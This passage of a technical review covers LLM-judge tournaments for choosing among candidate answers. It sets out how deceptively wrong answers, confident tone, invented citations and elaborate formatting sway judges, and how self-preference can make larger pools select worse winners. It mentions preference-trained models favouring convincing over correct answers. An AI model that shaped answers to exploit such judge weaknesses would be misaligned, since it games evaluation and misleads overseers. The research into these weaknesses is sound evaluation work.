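p_i′ = p_i (p_i + 2 Σ_{j≠i} p_j w_ij).

The formula simplifies to p_i′ = 2 p_i m_i, where m_i is type i's average win rate against the field in that round, counting a match against its own type as half a win. A 60% win rate multiplies a type's share by 1.2, and a 40% win rate multiplies it by 0.8. The field changes from round to round, so a type that grows at first can shrink later.

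### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, half of a model's answers are correct, 45% are plainly wrong and 5% are deceptively wrong, meaning they look better to the judge than correct answers. A correct answer beats a plainly wrong one 90% of the time. A deceptive answer beats a correct one 80% of the time and a plainly wrong one 90% of the time.

In the first round, the share of correct answers becomes

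0.5 × (0.5 + 2 × (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2)) = 0.665.

The share of deceptive answers rises from 5% to 8.3%, while the share of plainly wrong answers falls from 45% to 25.2%. The tournament is working well so far, and the judge picks the correct answer in 83% of its matches against wrong answers of either kind.

The table gives the chance that the final winner is correct. For comparison, the judge in the second column is also right 83% of the time but is equally reliable against every wrong answer. In the last column, the judge makes the same errors as in the third, but a majority of five independent verdicts decides each match.

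| Candidates | Errors spread evenly | Errors favour deceptive answers | Same errors, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 70% |
| 4 | 81% | 77% | 78% |
| 8 | 91% | 77% | 70% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 52% |
| 32 | 99% | 57% | 30% |
| 64 | over 99% | 42% | 11% |

The two judges make equally many mistakes in the first round, but with 64 candidates one is almost always right and the other does worse than a random pick. This second judge soon eliminates the plainly wrong answers, which make up 90% of the wrong answers at the start, so the correct answers face more and more deceptive ones. As a result, although the judge itself doesn't change, its accuracy in matches between a correct and a wrong answer falls from 83% in the first round to 73% in the second, 50% in the third and 29% in the fourth.

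Taking a majority of five verdicts per match helps slightly in the smallest tournaments, where plainly wrong answers are still the main danger, because it raises a correct answer's chance of beating one from 90% to 99%. But it also raises a deceptive answer's chance of beating a correct one from 80% to 94%, because the majority usually overrides the occasional random verdict in the correct answer's favor. From eight candidates upwards, this second effect matters more. With unlimited verdicts per match, a deceptive answer would win every tournament it entered, so a correct answer could win only if the pool contained no deceptive ones, which happens 4% of the time with 64 candidates.

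The size of the effect depends on the invented numbers. If 1% of answers are deceptive and 49% are plainly wrong, the chance of a correct winner peaks at 92% with 16 candidates and is still 83% with 64. When deceptive answers are rare, it takes more rounds for them to dominate the remaining candidates, and many real tournaments are too small to have that many rounds.

### What the knockout guarantee assumes

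The second column of the table behaves as Chen and colleagues' guarantee promises, and the other two do not. Their theorem covers a knockout with n candidates, each correct with probability s, in which the majority of K verdicts decides each match:

chance of failure ≤ (1 − s)^n + r × e^(−2K(p − 0.5)²),

where r is the number of rounds. The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct candidate. For the second, their proof picks any correct candidate and follows its path through the bracket to the final. If the judge gets every match on that path right, a correct answer comes out at the top, and there are only r matches in which it can go wrong.

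The argument works because it requires p, the judge's accuracy on its worst pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, to be above 0.5. In the illustration, the judge's average accuracy is 83%, but p is 0.2 because the judge picks the correct answer only 20% of the time when the other answer is deceptive.

The recursion shows why 0.5 is the dividing line. Once nearly all the survivors are correct, a rare type of wrong answer that beats correct ones with probability w has its share of the survivors multiplied by about 2w each round. The type dies out if w is 0.45, but if w is 0.55 its share grows, at first by about 10% per round, and given enough rounds it overtakes the correct answers.

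Average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a real judge meets the assumption. In Guan and Du's tournaments, the judges picked the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, depending on the task and the model. They argue that judges this reliable are unlikely to eliminate a correct solution, whatever the bracket's structure. That follows if the errors are spread evenly, but the judge in the illustration also starts within this range, at 83%.

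Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the assumption itself by estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each question, giving more weight to later rounds because the surviving candidates are stronger. On a set of graduate-level science questions where this estimate was above 0.5, enlarging the tournament raised accuracy from 55% to 80%, where it leveled off. Under the theorem, it should have approached 100%. They point out that the estimate is only a proxy for the theorem's condition, so a few pairs of answers that the judge consistently gets wrong could explain the plateau. They also suggest that such pairs are more likely on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions, because comparing two answers helps little when the judge lacks the relevant fact.

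### Why a round-robin does not repair it

A round-robin doesn't eliminate a good candidate after a single loss, as a knockout does. Chen and colleagues give an example with one correct answer, A, and two wrong ones, B and C. A loses to B 60% of the time, so the knockout guarantee fails. But most of the pool is copies of C, which A beats 90% of the time and B beats only half the time. A's average win rate is 0.72 and B's is 0.52, so a round-robin with enough matches returns A.

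The round-robin condition requires some correct candidates to have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, and the deceptive answers in the illustration break it too. Against a random member of the pool, a deceptive answer wins 83% of its matches, a correct one 66.5% and a plainly wrong one 28%. A knockout gives a deceptive answer several chances to lose by luck, but a large round-robin averages the luck away and ranks a deceptive answer first. Bradley–Terry ranking doesn't help, since it gives the greatest strength to the candidate with the best record in a full round-robin.

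A round-robin can even fail where a knockout would succeed. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the correct answer beats each of two wrong answers 60% of the time, which satisfies the knockout guarantee. But one wrong answer beats the other 90% of the time, and the weaker one is common. The stronger wrong answer ranks first, with an average win rate of 0.72 to the correct answer's 0.58, because it beats the weaker one more often than the correct answer does.

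How much a round-robin helps depends on how many of the knockout's failures were bad luck. Guan and Du tested this on 300 chess problems that ask for a legal move, with eight candidates for each. The pool contained a correct answer for 80% of the problems. The knockout returned a correct answer for 70%, and a full round-robin, with four times as many matches, did so for 75.7%. More than half of the knockout's avoidable failures were therefore due to the draw or to isolated wrong verdicts. In the remaining 4.3% of problems, an incorrect answer still won after all 28 matches. These results come from a single task in which a wrong answer has few ways to look better than a right one, so the proportions could be quite different for essays or proofs.

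### Stable results can still be biased

Guan and Du also ran each tournament with five random draws to check whether the bracket matters. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, the highest and lowest overall scores differed by 1 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the task. They conclude that an unlucky draw rarely does serious harm, because most problems have several correct candidates, and when one gets a bad draw the others are still in the bracket. They compared only total scores, which would not show problems that switched from right to wrong if about as many switched the other way. The result is still reasonable evidence that luck has a limited effect on overall accuracy.

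A stronger candidate-attached bias can make the results more stable, because a candidate that the bias favors strongly enough wins from any place in the bracket. Stable results are therefore not evidence against this kind of bias. The same problem affects another check, which tested whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This held for 89% to 98% of triples, compared with 75% for a judge that tossed a coin each time, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100% despite its bias.

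## Length, formatting and confident tone

Length is the best-known trigger of candidate-attached bias, but formatting and tone also trigger it. Xu and colleagues have studied the effect on rankings most closely, by building pools of answers whose true quality they knew.

### Thirty answers about the Moon

Xu and colleagues assembled 30 answers to a request for an accurate overview of the Moon, using a bank of 12 true and 12 false statements. Each answer contains six statements, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Five answers in each pool are fully correct. Half the answers only list their statements. In the other half, each statement has a clause that sounds authoritative but adds no information. Xu and colleagues kept the use of these clauses almost uncorrelated with quality.

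Each of fifteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 870 verdicts per pool. Xu and colleagues ranked the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula and counted how many of the five fully correct answers made the top five.

When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated one in 100% of pairs. It also chose the markdown-formatted answer in 100% of the pairs that differed only in formatting. Obvious filler counted against an answer, so the judge was favoring apparent substance rather than length.

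The bonus in the table is the estimated advantage a judge gives to elaboration, measured on the Bradley–Terry scale. The last column includes a correction explained below.

| Judge | Pools | Bonus for elaboration | Top five found | Top five found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | +1.32 | 60% | 87% |
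| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 86% | 92% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1 | +0.22 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
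| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 12% | 8% |

The bias is strong in cheap judges and close to absent in the best ones, although the results for the best judges come from one to three pools each. A judge can have a noticeable bonus and still get a perfect result. DeepSeek-V4-flash did so, finding all five answers, presumably because it detected differences in quality well enough to outweigh the bonus.

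The bonuses are more useful for comparing judges than as absolute measurements. GPT-4o-mini's bonus of 0.98 implies that it would choose the elaborated answer in about 73% of equal-content pairs, but in the direct test it did so every time. The fitting procedure pulls all its estimates towards zero, which probably explains much of the gap.

The bias did little damage to the one answer a tournament returns. Averaged over the five most biased judges, the top-ranked answer was fully correct 97% of the time. The pool held five equally good answers, and at least one was nearly always elaborated, so judges that favored elaboration could usually still choose a correct answer. The bias could do more damage on a hard question, where the pool may contain only one correct candidate, because if style is random, that candidate is plain half the time.

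### How more comparisons settle on the wrong winner

Xu and colleagues' model uses different letters for the quantities in the earlier formula. A candidate's true quality is θ, x is 1 if the candidate is elaborated and 0 if it is plain, and c is the judge's bonus for elaboration. The judge then ranks candidates by apparent quality, θ + cx. Take three candidates and a judge with c = 1:

| Candidate | True quality θ | Elaborated (x) | Apparent quality θ + cx |
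|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

A is the best answer, but B beats it 62% of the time. A beats C 73% of the time, and B beats C 82% of the time. If the judge compares each pair once and the system breaks ties at random, A finishes first 33% of the time and B 56%. If the judge compares each pair 100 times, A's chance of having the most wins is well under 1%, because A can finish ahead of B only by chance and the extra comparisons reduce the effect of chance.

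Real judges behaved the same way in the Moon pools, where the biased judges' uncorrected rankings stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew. Asking about each pair in both orders and taking the majority didn't help either, because swapping the order leaves each answer's style unchanged. The five most biased judges found 61% of the best answers with or without this step.

### Why the verdicts cannot reveal the bonus

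Comparisons alone cannot reveal c, as noted earlier, and the proof takes one line of algebra. Raise the quality of every elaborated candidate by some amount δ and lower the judge's bonus by the same δ. A's lead over B in apparent quality becomes

(θ_A + δx_A) − (θ_B + δx_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B).

δ cancels in every pair, so each verdict is exactly as likely as before, whatever the value of δ and however many comparisons the judge makes.

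In the three-candidate example, an unbiased judge would produce the same win rates if the true qualities were 2, 2.5 and 1, in which case B would be the best answer.

Xu and colleagues say that psychometricians have long known this problem from the statistics of tests and raters. They object that people report "debiased" scores from language-model judges as if the data had determined the correction, when an assumption did.

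### Length-controlled win rates

Leaderboards had a correction for length before this work. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes the method as a regression-based adjustment borrowed from causal inference. The regression predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and other factors, then estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

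A leaderboard can adjust for length because each model answers many prompts, sometimes at greater length than the reference model and sometimes less, so length varies while the model stays the same. A candidate in a tournament has only one length, so there is no comparable variation for estimating length's effect. Even on a leaderboard, the adjustment can remove credit for real quality if a model's longer answers are also its better ones.

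### Correcting the ranking in a tournament

The correction in the table assumes that elaborated answers are no better on average than plain ones. If they rank higher on average, the correction treats the difference as the judge's bonus and subtracts most of it. With this correction, the share of the top five found rose by 20 to 32 percentage points for the five most biased judges. Only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for their individual gains to reach statistical significance. Adjusting the final scores for length worked equally well.

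Xu and colleagues built the Moon pools so that the assumption held. They also tried the correction on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings, where longer summaries tend to be better. There, the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and it became a loss at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60. The loss began at the lowest correlations when the judge's bias was weak or the pool had only 15 candidates, a common size for a tournament.

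In small pools, quality and style can also easily line up by chance. In the three-candidate example, the elaborated answers have an average apparent quality of 1.75, and the plain one has 2. The correction would treat this gap as a bias against elaboration and raise B's score further. With a simulated unbiased judge, the correction also lowered the share of the top five found from 86% to 79%.

A safer approach is to check the correction against trusted labels, which are pairs of answers where a person or a reliable judge has already picked the better one. The system applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues used 60 pools to simulate 6,000 of these decisions for each number of labels. With five labels, the check wrongly approved the correction twice. With ten or more it never did, though 60 pools are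 too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

Ten labels mostly protect against harm but don't capture much of the benefit. Among the pools that needed the correction, the check approved it in only 34%, and the share of the top five found rose from 61% without correction to 70%. Forty labels raised the share to 76%, and always applying the correction raised it to 85%. The labels cost about ten times as much as judging one pool with GPT-4o-mini, but a system can reuse the decision for similar questions. It would need to check again if the questions changed enough for length to start tracking quality. Labels from a stronger judge are useful only if that judge doesn't share the bias.

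The third approach measures the bonus directly by presenting the same content in two styles. Both versions have the same θ, so only the bonus and the order effect can affect the judge's verdict between them. Showing the pair in both orders separates these two effects. Xu and colleagues tested this with four small open models. Even with only eight pieces of content, each in a plain and an elaborated version, the verdicts were about 49,000 times more probable under the best estimate of the bonus than under the worst-fitting value within one point of it.

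This is the only one of the three that needs neither trusted labels nor a guess about how style relates to quality. But Xu and colleagues built their answers from ready-made statements, so they could add empty clauses without changing the facts. In a real tournament, a language model would have to rewrite the candidates, and it might correct or introduce mistakes. If it did, the measured bonus would include a real difference in quality.

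### When length is a fair sign of quality

A judge's preference for longer answers is a bias only if it is stronger than the actual link between length and quality. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human ones on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. On the ordinary pairs, the judge preferred the longer answer 55% of the time and humans preferred it 56% of the time, so there was no length bias to correct. On one set of misleading pairs, the judge preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, compared with 13% for humans. A correction fitted to the human verdicts raised the judge's accuracy on that set from 58% to 86% and left its accuracy on the ordinary pairs almost unchanged.

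Whether judges prefer the longer answer also depends on why it is longer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) tested judges on pairs in which one answer had been padded and pairs in which one had been truncated. Every judge preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in at least 88% of cases, but a judge that simply rewarded length would also do very well on these pairs. On the padded pairs, three judges clearly favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one.

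The case for correcting for length in a tournament depends on whether longer candidates from the same model, answering the same question, are more often correct. This may vary by task. A longer proof may include a step that a shorter one skips, or it may just repeat itself. A developer with some labelled questions can check whether length predicts correctness before deciding whether to correct for it.

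### Newer judges and padding

More recent measurements suggest that a general preference for length has mostly disappeared. Norman and colleagues found a length effect below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench, though they warn against assuming this holds for other tasks or scoring instructions.

Lukassen and colleagues found that judges' bias toward longer answers has reversed. They took 500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, each with a clear answer and a less clear one, and padded one of the two with redundant sentences. They told the judges to ignore length. Padding the less clear answer lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for the clearer one from 86% to 72%. For the typical language model from 2026, padding the less clear answer hardly changed the verdicts, but padding the clearer one lowered the model's preference for it from 97% to 85%.

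Penalizing the padding may be reasonable, since redundant sentences make an answer less clear. It also couldn't make these judges choose a wrong answer, because both answers in each pair were meant to be correct. The padding is more like the obvious filler that GPT-4o-mini penalized than the authoritative clauses in the Moon answers, so a judge that penalizes padding could still reward elaboration that looks informative.

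Professional formatting has a limited effect on newer judges too. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added headings and typeset equations to wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, and left the correct solutions as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, and Gemma 4, a much smaller model, chose it 91.2% of the time.

### Confident wording and false authority

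Tone can change a verdict without changing the length of an answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "very confidently" or "I'm not sure" to pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one confident, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 52.2%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 93.3% to 90.3%. The judges generally favored plain wording most, then confident wording, then hedged wording.

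So the effect was mainly a penalty for admitting doubt. In a separate test where people marked single answers against a reference, hedging barely affected their accuracy.

Confident wording also tends to raise pointwise scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 504 research papers in confident and in hedged wording, keeping the content and length the same. Six language models then reviewed each version separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, by ratios ranging from 1.3:1 to 7:1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest ratio, scoring the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest.

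When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident papers, all three models they tested this way gave lower scores. Removing confident phrases again had a smaller effect. However, the hedged papers were unusually cautious, with about nine times as many hedges as the originals, so their claims may not be quite the same. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) also reports that all seven models it lists gave higher pointwise scores to confident job-interview answers. The gap was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, at 3.74 to 2.44. Some of the paper's sample answers differ slightly in content as well as tone.

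In pairwise comparisons, invented authority seems to mislead judges more than a confident tone does. Yin and colleagues tested both by rewriting answers to questions about common misconceptions. In the confidence test, the wrong answer was assertive and the correct one hedged. In the authority test, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, and the correct one cited nothing. The table shows how often each judge still chose the correct answer.

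| Judge | Wrong answer sounds confident | Wrong answer cites false authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% |

Yin and colleagues do not report accuracy for the original answers, so the table cannot show how many of these errors the rewriting caused. But the questions in both tests come from the same source, so the gap between the columns is still informative. Adding a warning about false authority to the judge's instructions raised Claude's accuracy to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%.

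Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite reaction to invented citations. Their typical 2026 judge chose the better of two answers 67% of the time with no citation, but only 31% of the time when the better answer had one. The type of citation may explain the difference. They attached a bracketed reference to the end of an ordinary answer, and some of these references were absurd, such as Nelson Mandela commenting on a bird leaving its nest. An obviously fake reference makes an answer look worse. The false sources in Yin and colleagues' test were part of the argument, and a plausible source can make a false claim look researched.

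An emotional tone had an even larger effect. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the clearer of two correct answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical 2026 judge's preference for it fell from 97% to 30%. This probably matters little in a tournament, because a model's answers to the same mathematics question rarely differ in emotional tone. Hedging is more likely to matter, because its answers can easily differ in how much doubt they express. If the model hedges more when it is wrong, a judge that penalizes hedging will sometimes pick the correct answer for that reason.

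Style may also matter most when both answers are right or both are wrong. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt) used pairwise verdicts to rank between 10 and 27 models on tests with known answers. About 60% of pairs were of this kind, and in them the judges relied on superficial cues. Repetitive text, for example, lowered an answer's chance of winning from 81% to 29%, but this effect disappeared when only one answer was correct. The resulting rankings stayed close to the models' rankings by accuracy.

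That is encouraging for tournaments, but a ranking of whole models averages over many questions, so it can hide individual questions where a polished wrong answer beats a correct one.

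## The judge's preference for its own style

Besides length, formatting and confidence, which any reader can see, a judge may respond to how closely an answer resembles what it would have written. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text or that of similar models. Researchers have proposed three causes: the judge recognizes its own writing, it favours text to which it assigns high probability, or its own answers really are better.

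### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognize it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each favoured their own summaries of news articles over summaries by another model or a person. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognizing their own text, their self-preference rose or fell with that ability. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed their preference when false labels credited them with the other summary. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation alone doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

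A judge could also favour its own text without recognizing it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and it tends to be low for the model's own writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested six open models on chatbot answers that people had already compared. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and this extra preference was about as strong when neither answer was their own.

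Perplexity explains only part of this preference, though. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues had judges compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in perplexity, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' preference for their own model family, using Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. It compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other three judges. Qwen's answers got 7.6 points more support from the Qwen judge, and Yi's answers got the same boost from the Yi judge. The average across the four families was 6.7 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families instead gives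 a preference of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

Judges also assigned about twice as much probability per word fragment to text from their own model family as to text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it, because something else could make a text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge.

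### Separating favouritism from merit

Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so a judge that leaned toward the usual winner would show a similar gap. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own and others' answers can falsely suggest bias when the other answers are worse.

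One remedy is to compare the judge with other judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers differ from "gold" judgments that stand in for true quality. *UDA* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own answers on the Arena Hard benchmark ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. If the other judges are right, some models underrate themselves.

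Questions with known answers avoid that uncertainty. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. On MATH-500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 97% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time.

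Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses that answer in 95 of those 96. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other four, it wrongly chooses its own answer only three or four times, compared with 95 times correctly.

Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a judge that couldn't solve the problem may not recognize a correct solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the judge's extra support for its own wrong answer then counts as self-preference. The table shows the average probability the judge assigned to choosing the wrong answer over a better one. The middle column is calculated from their figures.

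| Judge and test | Own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH-500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU (factual questions) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

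Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. The remainder was larger in some of the bigger models, but those results rest on only 20 to 59 wrong answers each. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they wrote out long reasoning first. With the new control, Roytburg and colleagues found that this benefit was inconsistent, and that Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more when they reasoned first.

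The control isolates self-preference, but all of the judge's errors affect a tournament, whatever their cause. If Qwen2.5-72B judges its own wrong answer against a correct one, the wrong answer has a 54% chance of advancing.

### When several models supply the candidates

Self-preference can decide matches directly when the pool contains answers from several models. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave their own family 55.1% of the support in matches against other families, averaged over all four families so that differences in quality cancel out. Suppose a judge from model X's family decides a knockout among eight candidates, each equally likely to come from X or from an equally good model Y. If X's answers have a 55% chance of winning each match against Y's, X supplies the winner 57% of the time. With 64 candidates, this rises to 65%. The bias does not lower the winner's average quality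 here, because the two models are equally good.

Self-preference does harm when the judge's own model is wrong and another model is right. Suppose half the candidates are correct answers from another model, half are wrong, and the judge behaves like Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500. If a third model wrote the wrong answers, a correct answer beats a wrong one 66% of the time, and the eight-candidate knockout returns a correct answer 73% of the time. If the judge's own model wrote them, a correct answer wins only 46% of those matches, and the knockout returns one 44% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. With Llama-3.3-70B as judge, the same calculation would show no harm from self-preference, so a developer would need to measure the particular judge.

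A judge can also favour one model's answers without being related to that model. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), Stephan, Zhu and colleagues had pairs of models solve problems from three mathematics datasets. A judge then read both solutions, in both orders, and decided whether both were right, neither was right, or only the first or second was. When exactly one solution was right, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the right one. The gap in skill between the two models accounted for more than 78% of the variation in accuracy across pairs of models. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker one was.

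Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favour stronger models even when those models are wrong, perhaps because stronger models write more convincingly. The researchers could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from stylistic patterns such as sequences of parts of speech. That doesn't prove the judges relied on style, because style may also identify the stronger model, which is usually right. When the stronger model gets a problem wrong and the weaker one gets it right, the problem may invite a mistake that the judge makes too. The judge could also say that both answers were right, so an accuracy of 20% doesn't mean it chose the wrong answer in the other 80% of cases.

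Whatever the cause, this result weakens the case for mixed pools. The main reason to add a weaker model is that it sometimes solves a problem the stronger one misses, but the judge tends not to credit those answers. Stephan and colleagues found that judges reliably identified the better model overall but did not reliably improve accuracy on individual problems. It worked better to have the judge solve the problem itself and then take a majority vote of the three answers.

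### When one model writes every candidate

A general preference for one model's style has no effect if that model wrote the whole pool. If the judge adds the same bonus c to every candidate, A's lead over B is

(q_A + c) − (q_B + c) = q_A − q_B,

so the bonus cancels in every match, even if the judge and the writer are the same model.

A preference for the model's most typical phrasing does not cancel out across one model's samples, because some are more typical than others. This preference may help when the model's typical answers are right. When its most common answer is wrong, the judge may choose that answer, as a majority vote would. None of the perplexity studies above measured this effect within one model's samples, so its size is unknown.

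The more serious problem is that the judge may miss errors that it would make itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with accept/reject selection rather than a tournament. In their setup, a model keeps sampling answers until a judge, reading one at a time, accepts one as correct. They measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the model's ordinary accuracy.

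This benefit depends heavily on the judge's false-positive rate. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 75% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 10 points.

Across 21 models and nine sets of problems, Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from judging their own answers and most from using a judge from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. In a separate test with 12 models, judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

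Shared blind spots would explain this pattern, but part of the difference probably comes from whose answers the judge was checking. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already checked their work while solving in 96% and 73% of their outputs, respectively, which leaves less for a second check to find. A strong model's own answers also leave little room for improvement, while the other families include weaker models whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

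### Tournaments in which a model judges its own samples

Selection can still help when the same model writes and judges. Guan and Du tested this with two small models, using judges that each compared one aspect of the answers. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote and of the tournament, with eight candidates per problem.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash, vote | Gemini 2.5 Flash, tournament | GPT-5-mini, vote | GPT-5-mini, tournament |
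|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 88.0% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Harvard–MIT tournament | 37.6% | 38.7% | 25.8% | 35.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| Legal chess moves | 62.7% | 73.0% | 43.7% | 53.3% |

The tournament also won on a fifth test, choosing strong chess moves. On all five tests, it beat a method in which the same judges approved or rejected each answer separately. Some margins are small. With Gemini, the gain on the Harvard–MIT problems is one problem out of 93. Guan and Du did not have an unrelated model judge the same pools, so how much self-judging hurts the results remains unknown.

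In OpenDeepThink, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks its own programs. When it read programs one at a time, it accepted 96% of the working ones but also 38% of the failing ones. When it compared a working program with a failing one, it chose the working one in 86% of 500 pairs. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 59%, the share of pairs in which Gemini classified both programs correctly when it read them separately. That 59% counts every tie, where both programs got the same verdict, as a failure. Breaking ties at random would raise it to about 79%, so seeing the two programs together still helps, but by much less.

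Self-judging helped less on problems that Gemini usually failed. On 75 problems of medium difficulty, the first ranking raised the success rate from 76% to 95%, and every pool contained a working program. On 64 hard problems, it raised the rate from 11% to 23%, although half the pools contained a working program. The ranking captured 79% of the possible gain on the medium problems and 31% on the hard ones. Hard problems have fewer working candidates, which would produce some of this difference even if the judge were equally accurate on both.

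Comparing programs had no clear advantage on those hard pools. Judging each program separately 14 times put a working program on top for 26% of the problems, slightly more than the ranking's 23%. However, it took 280 judge calls instead of 40.

The drop on Humanity's Last Exam also suggests a problem with the judge. OpenDeepThink's top-ranked answers became less accurate over two rounds of rewriting, while the accuracy of the most common answer rose by 3.1 points. The pool still contained good answers, but Gemini ranked wrong ones above them more often.

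## Wrong answers that read as right, and the effect of larger pools

Some wrong answers have an ordinary length and tone and contain one false step, so measuring length or counting hedges won't reveal them. A tournament judge usually has no answer key, so it has to go by whether an answer looks correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that such a judge scores plausibility rather than correctness. Judges are useful because the two usually go together, but a program that fails only on an empty list can read as well as one that works.

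As Zhou notes, Sharma and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that both people and models trained on human preferences can prefer a convincingly written answer to a correct one.

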